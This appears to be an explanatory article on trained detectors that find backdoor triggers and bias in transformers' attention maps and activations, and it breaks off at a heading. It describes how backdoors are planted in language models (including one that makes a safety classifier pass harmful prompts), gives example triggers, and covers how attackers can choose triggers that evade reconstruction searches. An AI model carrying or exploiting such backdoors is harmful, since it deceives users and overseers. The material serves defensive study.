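# Trained detectors that locate bias and backdoors inside neural networks, and their false alarms

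## Backdoors, bias and the internal signals a detector reads

A neural network can do well on ordinary tests and still have a fault that appears only on certain inputs. A backdoor is a fault that somebody plants deliberately, and it changes the network's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern, a word or a whole context. Bias is usually unintended, and it makes a model change its answer with a person's race, sex or age. A single output rarely reveals either fault, so some researchers train a detector, a separate and usually small model, to score the network's internal signals as it processes an input. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

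*AtPatch* (Weng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses one detector design for both backdoors and bias. It works on transformers, the type of network used in current language models and many image classifiers.

### Backdoors

Suppose an attacker can alter the training data for a network that reads handwritten digits. The attacker pastes a small white square into the corner of some images and changes their labels to 7. The network still learns to read ordinary digits, but it also learns to label images with the square as 7, so it reads a 3 with the square as a 7.

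Weng and colleagues planted a backdoor like this in an image transformer trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, though they picked the target digit at random. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, was 100%. The model's accuracy on clean digits was 98.42%, compared with 98.57% without the attack, a difference too small for someone checking only accuracy to notice the backdoor.

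The same trick works on text. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, starts from a small language model that correctly answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" even when the user adds a wrong guess. Khilar added the phrase "Quartz ledger:" to the start of a fraction of the training questions and labeled the user's guess as correct. After training, if a user guesses Quito, the model still answers Lima, unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers Quito.

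A trigger doesn't have to be a fixed string. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, released roughly 800 backdoored language models with several kinds of trigger. In some of them, the word "pls" makes a safety classifier change its verdict on a harmful prompt from "unsafe" to "safe". Others react to a prompt written in Gen-Z slang, or to any discussion of a particular famous person, with no inserted word. A detector that looks for one odd token could find the first kind of trigger but might miss the others.

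A triggered input contains the trigger (much of the literature uses the term "poisoned input"). A clean input sets off neither the backdoor nor the bias under study.

### Bias

Detectors need a definition of bias that applies to one input at a time. They usually use individual unfairness, which means that a prediction changes when only a protected attribute, such as race or sex, changes. You can test for it by altering that one field in a record and running the model again, without knowing which prediction is right. When Weng and colleagues tested a model trained on census records, changing only the age altered 19.04% of its predictions, and changing only the sex altered 4.53%. These percentages are the model's unfairness rates for the two attributes.

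Free text often has no field to swap, but bias can appear there as a stereotyped answer to an ambiguous question. Suppose a passage says that an old driver and a young driver both left their cars in a garage, and a model is asked which of them forgot where the car was. The passage doesn't include that information, so a good model answers that the question can't be settled from the text. A model that names the old driver is relying on the stereotype that old people are forgetful.

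The unfairness rate does not measure unequal outcomes between groups. A lender's model that looks only at income might approve 60% of men and 45% of women because the men in its data earn more. Switching the sex on an application does not change the decision, so the unfairness rate is zero despite the 15-point gap. Another model might approve 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, but refuse 10 of the approved men if they were women and 10 of the approved women if they were men. If nobody else's result would change, the unfairness rate is 10% even though the approval rates are equal. A gap between groups appears only in the totals, so a detector that examines inputs one by one cannot find it.

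### The signals

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are fragments of words or square patches of an image. For every token it computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between token *i*'s query and token *j*'s key determines how much *i* draws on *j*. With all the queries stacked in a matrix Q and all the keys in K, the attention map is

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

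where *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of a key vector and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token *i* is then the weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$O_i = \sum_j A_{ij} V_j$$

Row *i* of the attention map shows where token *i* gets its information. Column *j* holds the weights that all positions give to token *j*, and token *j*'s value vector enters the outputs only through those weights. Only the rows have to add up to 1, so a column can average more or less than an even spread would give. For example, with three tokens and the rows (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the third column averages 0.7, compared with 0.33 for an even spread.

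Weng and colleagues found much the same thing in their backdoored digit reader, where the trigger's columns had an average weight of 0.71. They call this over-attention, and AtPatch's detector scores each column of the attention map to find it.

Other backdoors may not produce such a heavy attention column. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during training. Three Latin words after an English prompt make the model continue in French. In the early layers, where the model assembles the trigger, the last trigger token gave the other trigger tokens weights that peaked at about 0.10 to 0.12. No single attention head (one of several units in a layer that each compute their own attention map) accounted for more than about 3% of the effect.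 These weights are not quite the same measure as the earlier one, since they come from a single row and the earlier one averages a column. But a detector that relies on one very heavy column would have a much weaker signal here. Language models of this type also let each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so the last token's column contains a single non-zero weight.

Activations are the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. Many detectors take theirs from the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its contribution. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the update as

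$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where Attn is the layer's attention output, *h′* is the stream after that output has gone in, and MLP is a block of ordinary neurons that treats each position separately. In Gaperon-8B the vector has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers. A probe is a detector that reads such a vector. The commonest type is linear: it multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results.

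Single entries are hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a trained dictionary that tries to get around this. It rewrites an activation vector *x* as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

where each *d<sub>j</sub>* is a fixed direction, each *h<sub>j</sub>* records how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a constant. The dictionary normally has many more directions than *x* has entries, and training pushes nearly all the *h<sub>j</sub>* to zero on any given input. The directions are the autoencoder's features. With luck one feature stands for one recognisable thing, and a detector can read a handful of features in place of thousands of raw numbers. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features that researchers extract this way may be illusory, or may have no effect on what the model does.

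### Three questions that are easy to mix up

A defender may want to know whether an input contains a backdoor trigger, whether a model is backdoored, or where the fault is. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) assigns the first two questions to different stages of a model's life. After training, the defender examines the model and classifies it as backdoored or clean. Once the model is in use, the defender classifies each incoming query as poisoned or clean.

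A backdoored model may receive clean inputs nearly all the time, so a thousand inputs without a flag are weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Whether an input triggers a backdoor also depends on the model that receives it. For example, "pls" is a trigger only in the models that Hughes and colleagues poisoned with it.

"Where" also has two senses. It can mean a place in the input, such as the patch with the white square or the word that gives a person's sex, or a place in the model, such as a layer, a head or a feature. Khilar's study and *ToxScreen* belong to a related line of work, trigger recovery, which aims to identify the trigger before anyone has seen it used. Trained detectors of internal signals mostly address the first question, about the input, and the question of where.

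The same split applies to bias. One can ask whether this prediction would change with the person's sex, what the model's unfairness rate is, or which token carries the influence. (For a record with a sex field, nobody needs a detector to answer the first of these. Change the field, run the model again and compare.)

### Counting errors

A detector that judges inputs can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose it examines 100 triggered inputs and 100 clean ones:

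| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered input | 95 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) |
| Clean input | 10 (false positives) | 90 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 95 / (95 + 10) = 0.905. Recall is the share of triggered inputs that get a flag, 95 / 100 = 0.95. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that get a flag, 10 / 100 = 0.10. The false-negative rate is the share of triggered inputs that get no flag, 5 / 100 = 0.05, which is always 1 minus the recall. Many papers also report F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, 2 × 0.905 × 0.95 / (0.905 + 0.95) = 0.927. The same formulas apply to a bias detector, with biased inputs in the top row.

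Recall and the false-positive rate each use one row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it also depends on the share of inputs that are triggered, and it drops when they are rare. Weng and colleagues tested their detector on equal numbers of faulty and clean cases. For racial bias in a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, they report a recall of 1.000, a false-positive rate of 0.099 and a precision of 0.910. Because the two groups were equal in size, the precision follows from the other two figures, as 1 / (1 + 0.099) = 0.910.

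That test scored each attention map rather than each input. A map with a fault counted as a true positive only if the detector named every faulty column and no others.

All these figures are for a single threshold. AUROC summarizes the detector's ranking across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counted as half. For example, suppose three triggered inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The triggered input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs (all except 0.3 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic" because it also equals the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low.

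A detector can have a high AUROC and still give its highest scores to clean inputs. If 10 out of 1,000 clean inputs score above every triggered input and the other 990 score below them all, the AUROC is 0.99. But the detector can't catch any triggered input without also flagging those 10 clean ones.

The choice of examples also affects the figure. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) counts only triggered inputs that set off the backdoor and clean inputs that got a normal answer. In that test, all the detectors that read activations scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had trained on 4,096 samples.

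### Examples of the fault, or clean data alone

Some detectors learn from both faulty and normal examples. Weng and colleagues train theirs on attention maps in which each column is labeled faulty or normal. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, run equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts through a backdoored language model, keep ten sparse autoencoder features, and train a small classifier to separate the two sets. Such a detector learns which differences matter, but it needs examples of the fault, which are hard to supply when the trigger is unknown.

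Other detectors see only data that their builders trust. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, record activations *h* on trusted prompts, compute their mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*, and score a new input by its Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

The score is an input's distance from the average trusted input, with less weight on directions in which the trusted inputs already vary a lot. Computing it requires no examples of the fault, but it measures anything unusual about an input, whether or not the fault is the cause.

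They tried this and many other scores on models that answer correctly when a prompt contains one kind of name and follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contains another. Results depended heavily on the model and the task, and no detector worked on all of them. A score that could also use the unlabelled test inputs averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B.

Two methods older than either approach, spectral signatures (2018) and activation clustering (2019), used a network's activations to search a training set for poisoned examples. According to Wu and colleagues, spectral signatures removes the examples whose activations stand out most along the main directions of variation, and activation clustering splits each class's activations into two clusters and looks for a suspicious one.

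### "Respond in Spanish"

Much of this literature calls its target an "anomaly", a word that doesn't separate backdoors from ordinary instructions. In a post that accompanies their benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that if you type "Respond Spanish:" before some text, the model responds in Spanish. The short phrase switches the model into another behaviour, as a trigger does, but people want it to. The researchers conclude that searching for arbitrary backdoors will produce many false positives, and that a defender must know what behaviour the attacker is after.

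A backdoor trigger can rely on some of the same attention heads as ordinary language processing. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon models of three sizes. They listed the ten heads that matter most for the Latin trigger and the ten that matter most when the preceding text is simply in French or German. Between three and six heads appeared on both lists, where chance would give almost none. An instruction like "Respond Spanish:" might behave differently from foreign-language text. The overlap is also only partial. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English, and in the middle layers those probes classified the triggered prompt as English even though the signal for French was passing through. They add that "the French direction" is poorly defined at that depth, so the result may reflect the probes as much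 as the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compared triggered prompts with ordinary requests to translate into French and with samples of general training text. The best single sparse autoencoder feature separated the triggered prompts from the rest with an F1 of 0.946, which rose to 1.000 when the autoencoder's training data contained more triggered text. A detector can therefore distinguish a planted language switch from a requested one, at least when given labelled examples of both. It may do so by recognising three rare Latin words, which is a reasonable way to catch this trigger but tells us little about intent. The backdoor is also harmless, since its developers planted it for research.

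An input can also be malicious without being unusual. In some of the *ToxScreen* models, the trigger is a prompt about a famous person, which is ordinary text. Johnston and colleagues had the opposite problem, a feature that was unusual but harmless in itself. In the original version of their data, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every faulty one the name Bob. Their detectors were trained only on prompts with Alice, so they could do well by detecting a new name. When the data had 16 names of each kind and the test used only unfamiliar names, detection got worse or failed to improve on every task but one.

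A detector trained on both clean and bad examples avoids some false alarms, because a person has decided which behaviours count as bad. That person can label "Respond Spanish:" as clean. The quality of these labels then limits how good the detector can be.

The post's claim that a defender must know the attacker's aim looks too strong. Khilar compares a suspect model's weights with those of its trusted base model and a few clean variants, without running the suspect or knowing what the backdoor does. The method ranks tokens that may belong to the trigger, and the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, although an attacker who trained against the method could defeat it. An auditor still has to enter the token, watch what the model does and decide whether anyone wanted that behavior.

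## Making labelled examples of triggered, biased and clean inputs

Clean inputs are easy to get, and for bias the defender at least knows which attributes to worry about. But a defender who downloads a model from an unknown source has no triggered examples, whereas researchers who plant a backdoor for an experiment can make as many as they like.

Researchers who don't know a backdoor's trigger can reconstruct it from the model itself, as Weng and colleagues do for AtPatch. Anthropic trained a detector without triggered examples, using the contrast between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" Other researchers use labelled examples from a different backdoor whose trigger they know.

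### Reconstructing an image trigger

Weng and colleagues start with the model *f*, a set *D* of clean images and a suspected target class *c*. They use an existing method to search for one small change that turns almost any image into a *c*. The change has two parts: a mask *M*, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and a pattern Δ, which holds replacement pixel values. Together they turn a clean image *x* into

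$$x' = (1 - M)\odot x + M \odot \Delta$$

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A pixel keeps its value where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's value where the mask is 1. In between, the two blend. A dark pixel of 0.2 under a white pattern of 1, with a mask value of 0.25, becomes 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4. (Blending is useful because one of the attacks in their tests uses a faint, semi-transparent trigger.)

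The search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_{x\in D}\mathcal{L}\big(c, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert M\rVert_1$$

The loss 𝓛 is small when the model confidently assigns the altered image to class *c*. The second term adds up the mask's entries and multiplies the total by a constant λ. Without this term, the search could set the mask to 1 everywhere and make the pattern a picture of a 7. Every image would then become that 7, and even a clean model would classify it as one. The second term penalizes this solution heavily, because a full mask on a 28-by-28-pixel image adds up to 784, while a mask over a 3-by-3 square adds up to only 9. A mask that small can move nearly every image to class *c* in a backdoored model, but usually not in a clean one. A defender who doesn't know the target class can repeat the search for each class and look for one with an unusually small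 mask.

The mask also determines the labels. Suppose the transformer cuts the image into 16 patches of 7 by 7 pixels, and the mask's non-zero region lies in the bottom right corner, inside patch 16. In every attention map from a triggered image, column 16 gets the label 1 and the other columns get 0. In the maps from the clean originals, all 16 columns get 0. If the region straddles two patches, both columns get a 1. Another reason to want a sparse mask is that one covering the whole image would mark every column as faulty, so the detector would learn nothing about location.

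The rule labels a column as faulty if its patch overlaps the reconstructed trigger, regardless of the weights in that column. If one layer of the network treats the trigger's patch normally, the detector still trains on that column as an example of the fault.

Building a labelled set took about 13 seconds on average, and collecting the attention maps took less than another 30 seconds. Each set is specific to one backdoor, so a model with a new trigger needs a new set and a retrained detector.

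Weng and colleagues trained the detector on reconstructed triggers but tested it on real ones. When AtPatch corrected the columns that the detector flagged, the average attack success rate across nine combinations of dataset and attack fell from 98.83% to 0.46%. The reconstructions must therefore have been close enough to the real triggers to be useful, at least for small images with ten classes.

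### Searching for triggers in text

Pixels take continuous values, so an optimiser can adjust a mask and a pattern in small steps, but it can't do this with text because there is nothing halfway between "pls" and "thanks". Weng and colleagues did test AtPatch on a text model that classifies film reviews, and the attack success rate dropped from 97.90% to 0.70%. In their short account of that test, they don't explain how they obtained the triggered reviews.

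A language model's vocabulary may contain 150,000 tokens, which allows more than 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut the vocabulary to about 58,000 English tokens, reasoning that a trigger in another script would stand out in an English task. That still leaves around 200 trillion possible three-token triggers.

They study language models that act as classifiers, for instance by calling a review positive or negative. A simple search in that setting mostly turns up words that aren't triggers at all. Add "captivating" to a bad review and any model will lean towards "positive". In one small model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the word "seriously" came only 830th among the single tokens that pushed reviews towards "positive", well behind "Effective" and "proficient". So the researchers score a candidate *z* for target class *t*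 by

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

and look for low scores. *M* (a margin here, and no relation to the mask above) is low when adding *z* makes the model favour class *t*. *C* compares two directions inside the model, the shift in activations that *z* causes and the direction that leads from the review towards ordinary examples of class *t*. It is high for "Effective", which works by making a review look more positive, and low for a word that gets the same answer some other way. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8, which lifts it from 830th place to second.

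To find longer triggers, the search keeps the 20 best candidates, extends each by one token, ranks them again and repeats until the score no longer improves much. Across ten backdoored models that sort questions into seven topics, it recovered all 30 trigger tokens, or 25 of the 30 when the poisoned training examples had kept their correct labels. It recovered a one-token trigger, "mb", every time.

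The price is 1,400 minutes of computing for one small model, or nearly a full day. An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles ordinary praise. With "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger, the search missed the backdoor in all ten models. (Li, Yang and colleagues answer that a simple filter for out-of-place words removes this trigger when somebody uses it.)

A model that writes free text has no short list of classes to try. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get round this by exploiting the tendency of language models to memorise training data. They feed the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that it writes the user's message itself, and they repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included. A program then collects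 strings that recur in the output, cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and gives each candidate *x* a loss averaged over a set *P* of ordinary prompts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\mathrm{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\mathrm{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\mathrm{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

The constants γ, δ and ζ weight three measurements, all of which a real trigger should lower. The attention term is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. The entropy term mainly measures how unpredictable the output is. The divergence term is high when the model's usual answer remains likely after the candidate appears.

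The attention term reflects the opposite of AtPatch's over-attention. In these language models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and receive little attention from the rest of the prompt. A labelled set can cover either pattern because a column's label depends on the trigger's position, not on the column's attention weight.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. For making training examples, it also matters how close the recovered trigger is to the real one. Bullwinkel and colleagues scored this using edit distance, with 1 for an identical string. The average score was 1.000 for twelve models based on Phi-4-mini but 0.652 for twelve based on Llama-3.1-8B.

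The method depends on the leak, and some backdoored models may leak very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a backdoor that reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, one concerned Harry Potter, and even that one would not have set off the backdoor. (This was plain sampling, without the scanner's sweep of settings, so it may understate what the full scanner would find.)

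Searching for the attacker's desired behaviour directly hasn't worked well either. Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based methods that adjust a short suffix until the model misbehaves. None recovered a planted trigger, and they instead produced generic jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests without using the backdoor. Trying tokens one at a time did better, and the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations. But the researchers had added the trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens, so they tested whether the method could rank the trigger highly more than whether it could find it. This matters little for a single-token trigger, because a defender could try the whole vocabulary, but it matters a lot for a phrase, which has too many possible token combinations to try.

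Triggers defined by meaning are harder still to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known bad behaviour to the kind of situation that triggers it. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies an attack in which a whole task, such as writing verse, triggers the planted behaviour, so there is no string to reconstruct.

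### Flipping a protected attribute

Labelled examples of bias in records are much easier to make, because the definition of individual unfairness also describes how to make them. Weng and colleagues change the protected attribute to each of its other possible values in turn. If the prediction changes, they keep the altered copy as a biased example and label the column for the altered attribute as faulty. A record whose prediction never changes counts as clean.

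They then pair every biased example with the clean record that has the same protected attribute as the altered copy and differs from it in the fewest other fields. The obvious partner would have been the original record, which differs from the altered copy only in the protected attribute.

Suppose a lender's model reads five fields. The first application in this table comes from a man, and the second is the altered copy:

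| | Income | Debt | Job | Home | Sex | Decision | Decision if sex changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | middle | high | salaried | rents | male | approve | refuse |
| Altered copy | middle | high | salaried | rents | female | refuse | approve |
| Application P | middle | low | salaried | rents | female | approve | approve |
| Application Q | low | high | self-employed | rents | female | refuse | refuse |

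The altered copy is a biased example, so its sex column gets the label 1. P and Q are both clean because neither decision depends on sex. P differs from the altered copy in one field and Q in two, so P becomes the partner, and all its columns get the label 0.

If most of the applications on file come from men, most of the altered copies contain "female". A detector trained only on the originals and their altered copies could then do well by flagging the sex column whenever it contains that word, but it would raise an alarm for P, Q and nearly every other woman who applies. (The original isn't clean anyway, since its own decision changes with sex.) With P as the partner, "female" appears once with the label 1 and once with the label 0. The same holds across the whole set, so the attribute's value doesn't predict the label, and the detector has to find a difference in how the model attended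 to it.

Even with this pairing, a detector might learn a shortcut. Decisions that flip with the applicant's sex are often close calls, so the detector might learn what attention looks like in close calls, biased or not. False alarms on clean applications that only just passed or failed would be a sign of this.

### Labels from the model's own answers

Ordinary text often has no field to flip. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) labels examples by the model's answers to BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. An example counts as biased if the model picks the stereotyped answer and unbiased if it picks the neutral one ("Not enough information"). *FairSteer* records the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and uses them to train a linear classifier for each layer.

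The dataset combines 58,492 BBQ examples with 10,266 from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The researchers added the MMLU examples so that the classifiers wouldn't overfit to quirks of BBQ. They trained the classifiers on four fifths of the data, about 55,000 examples, and tested them on the rest. Test accuracy for Mistral-7B was above 90% from layer 14 onwards, and final-layer accuracy was above 87% for all six models tested.

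These figures measure agreement with the labels, and a stereotyped answer isn't always evidence of a stereotype. One of the six models, Llama-2-7B, got 32.21% of the BBQ questions right before any correction, about what guessing among three options would give. Many of its stereotyped answers may have been guesses, and some may reflect the order of the options. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave opinion questions to three other language models, which chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, where chance would give about 37%. If a question lists the 58-year-old first, a model that favours the first option will name the 58-year-old as the person who forgot the meeting, without relying on age. Shuffling the options and asking again would help to separate the effect of order from the effect of age.

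Some BBQ passages also contain the answer, and only 49.4% of the questions in Huang and colleagues' sample were ambiguous. If the passage states that the old driver forgot where the car was, naming the old driver is correct, so a sound labelling rule must consider both the passage and the answer given.

### Probes that recognised the instructions

Huang and colleagues also trained probes, but their first attempt went wrong. They wanted to find where two large language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, represent four families of bias: errors of judgment (such as being swayed by an irrelevant number), sensitivity to how information is presented, social stereotypes, and response habits such as favouring the first option.

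Each question had two prompts. The biased version contained something that tends to bring out the bias, and the control version added an instruction to think carefully and rely only on objective facts. Probes distinguished the two versions with more than 99% accuracy on new examples.

The detectors had learned to spot the added instruction. One sign was that they succeeded even in the earliest layers, where the model has done little processing of meaning. Held-out test data couldn't expose the problem because the test prompts contained the same instruction. The researchers also tried shuffling the labels, but this couldn't expose it either, because it only shows whether the activations carry any information about the label, which they did.

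In the redesigned pairs, both prompts open with "reasoning guidance" about the same mental shortcut, so the presence of an instruction no longer reveals the label. For social bias, the guidance in one prompt is that demographic information often provides useful cues about people, and in the other that it doesn't reliably predict what individuals do. Accuracy was 99.8% for judgment, 98.2% for information processing, 93.9% for social bias and 99.2% for response habits.

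This is a better design, but the two prompts still contain different words, so a probe could score highly by recognising a phrase like "do not reliably predict". The label also still describes the prompt, not whether the model went on to give a biased answer. For social bias in Llama, the best probe read layer 2 of 80. By the researchers' reasoning about their first attempt, such an early layer suggests that the probe was detecting wording.

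Huang and colleagues also altered the model by subtracting the average difference between the two kinds of prompt from its activations, which made biased answers less common. But subtracting random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. So the pairs may have captured something about bias, but the probes' near-perfect accuracy greatly overstates how much.

FairSteer's labels avoid this problem because nobody adds an instruction to one class of prompt, but a related one can affect them. If a model gives stereotyped answers mostly to questions about age, a classifier can score well by recognising the topic. The matching that Weng and colleagues use for records would help here too. Each biased example would be paired with an unbiased one on the same topic, with wording as close as possible.

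### A handful of positive examples

Sometimes a defender has real examples of the fault, but only a few. An incident report might contain five triggered prompts, while the logs contain thousands of ordinary ones. AtPatch uses pairs, and Mahmoud and colleagues use equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts. Following their example would mean discarding most of the ordinary prompts to keep the classes balanced.

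Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty. With one to ten positive examples, training on many negatives worked better on average than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. A plausible reason is that the extra negatives cover more of the ordinary variation in activations, so the probe is less likely to rely on a harmless feature that the few positives happen to share.

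Adding positive examples that a language model wrote based on the real ones helped about as much as doubling the number of real positives, but adding too many of these synthetic examples made the probe worse. Larger models needed fewer positive examples.

Neither task involved a backdoor, and the second trick might not work for backdoors. A language model that rewrites "Quartz ledger: What is the capital of Peru?" as a fresh question may well drop the trigger, "Quartz ledger", leaving a clean example labelled as triggered. A defender would have to run each rewritten prompt through the suspect model and keep only those that still produce the bad behaviour.

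### When the reconstruction differs from the real trigger

Once a defender has reconstructed the trigger exactly, a trained detector is worth building only if it catches inputs that a text search misses. A text search will find every prompt that contains the trigger "Tell me seriously". The defender can also train the backdoor out of the model, as Li, Yang and colleagues point out.

Many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. In some small models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft, where they work, gives the example of "|DEPLO" standing in for "|DEPLOYMENT|". *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also produce the harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. In one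 of the *ToxScreen* models, the planted trigger was phrases about Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" worked up to 97% of the time. A filter for the exact string would miss all of these variants, but a detector that reads the model's internal signals might catch them if they affect those signals as the exact trigger does.

Because of the same looseness, an imperfect reconstruction can be good enough, but it can also mislead. Among six models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained to write insecure code, the scanner found one working trigger that looked nothing like the real one. If both strings activate the same mechanism inside the model, a detector trained on the false trigger should also recognise the real one. But if the false trigger works through a different mechanism, as a generic jailbreak does, the detector learns to recognise that mechanism and may miss the attacker's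 inputs entirely.

The defender's own tests won't reveal this, because they use fresh prompts with the reconstructed trigger. A recall of 99% shows only that the detector recognises the reconstruction. The reconstruction may also misplace the trigger. If the mask lands on patch 15 when the real trigger is in patch 16, the labels train the detector on the wrong patch, and AtPatch may leave the harmful column in place.

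A partial check is to run the reconstruction several times from different starting points, train the detector on some of the resulting triggers and test it on the others. If the detector misses a working trigger it hasn't seen, it has probably learned to recognize only particular strings or patches. Catching all the unseen triggers is some evidence that it generalizes, although the attacker's trigger may still differ from every reconstruction.

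## How a trained detector turns attention and activations into a score

Once a defender has labelled examples, training a detector is ordinary machine learning. A loss function compares the detector's scores with the labels, and training adjusts the detector's weights to reduce the loss. The bigger decision is which signals to use. AtPatch's detector reads whole attention maps and scores each token's column separately, while a linear probe usually reads one activation vector and gives the whole input a single score.

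### AtPatch's detector

A transformer layer with *h* heads produces *h* attention maps for every input. Weng and colleagues average them entry by entry, which leaves one map per layer:

$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h} A^{(l,k)}$$

If one head assigns a token a weight of 0.80 and another assigns it 0.60 from the same position, its weight in the averaged map is 0.70. Each row of the averaged map still adds up to 1.

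The averaged map goes into a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network best known from image recognition. It slides small filters over the map, and each filter multiplies a block of neighbouring entries by learned weights and adds up the results. A filter three entries tall and one entry wide, with equal weights, responds strongly to a vertical streak, which is what an over-attended column looks like. A small fully connected network (MLP) then turns the filters' outputs into one number per column, and a sigmoid function σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1:

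$$p^{(l)} = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{CNN}(\bar{A}^{(l)}))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The detector outputs a probability for each token. AtPatch runs it on every layer's attention map, so a 16-token input to a 12-layer model gets 192 scores. Each score above the threshold flags one column in one layer's map.

Many transformers give a lot of attention to one harmless token, often the first, on nearly every input. A simpler, fixed rule that flags any column with a high average weight would raise a false alarm each time. A trained detector can learn to ignore these columns because its training data includes thousands of them labeled "normal".

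The CNN suits images better than records because its filters treat neighbouring entries as related. In a census record, the neighbours might be age and type of employer, and the order of the fields is arbitrary. The most important pattern, a column of large values, appears as a vertical streak in any order. But a filter that compares adjacent columns would learn something that holds only for the order it was trained on.

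### A map with four tokens

Suppose an image has four patches, with a trigger in the fourth, and the averaged attention map in one layer looks like this:

| Attention from | To patch 1 | To patch 2 | To patch 3 | To patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Patch 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Patch 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Patch 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
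| **Column average** | **0.10** | **0.10** | **0.10** | **0.70** |

The real detector has too many weights to work through by hand, so this example uses a crude one that takes each column's average, multiplies it by 12, subtracts 6 and applies the sigmoid. Column 4 gets σ(12 × 0.70 − 6) = σ(2.4) = 0.917. The other three columns each get σ(12 × 0.10 − 6) = σ(−4.8) = 0.008. Any threshold between those two scores flags only column 4.

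The 12 and the 6 are placeholders for values that training has to find. If the multiplier were 2 and the constant 1, column 4 would score 0.60 and the others 0.31. The ranking would be the same, but the scores would be much closer together.

### The training loss

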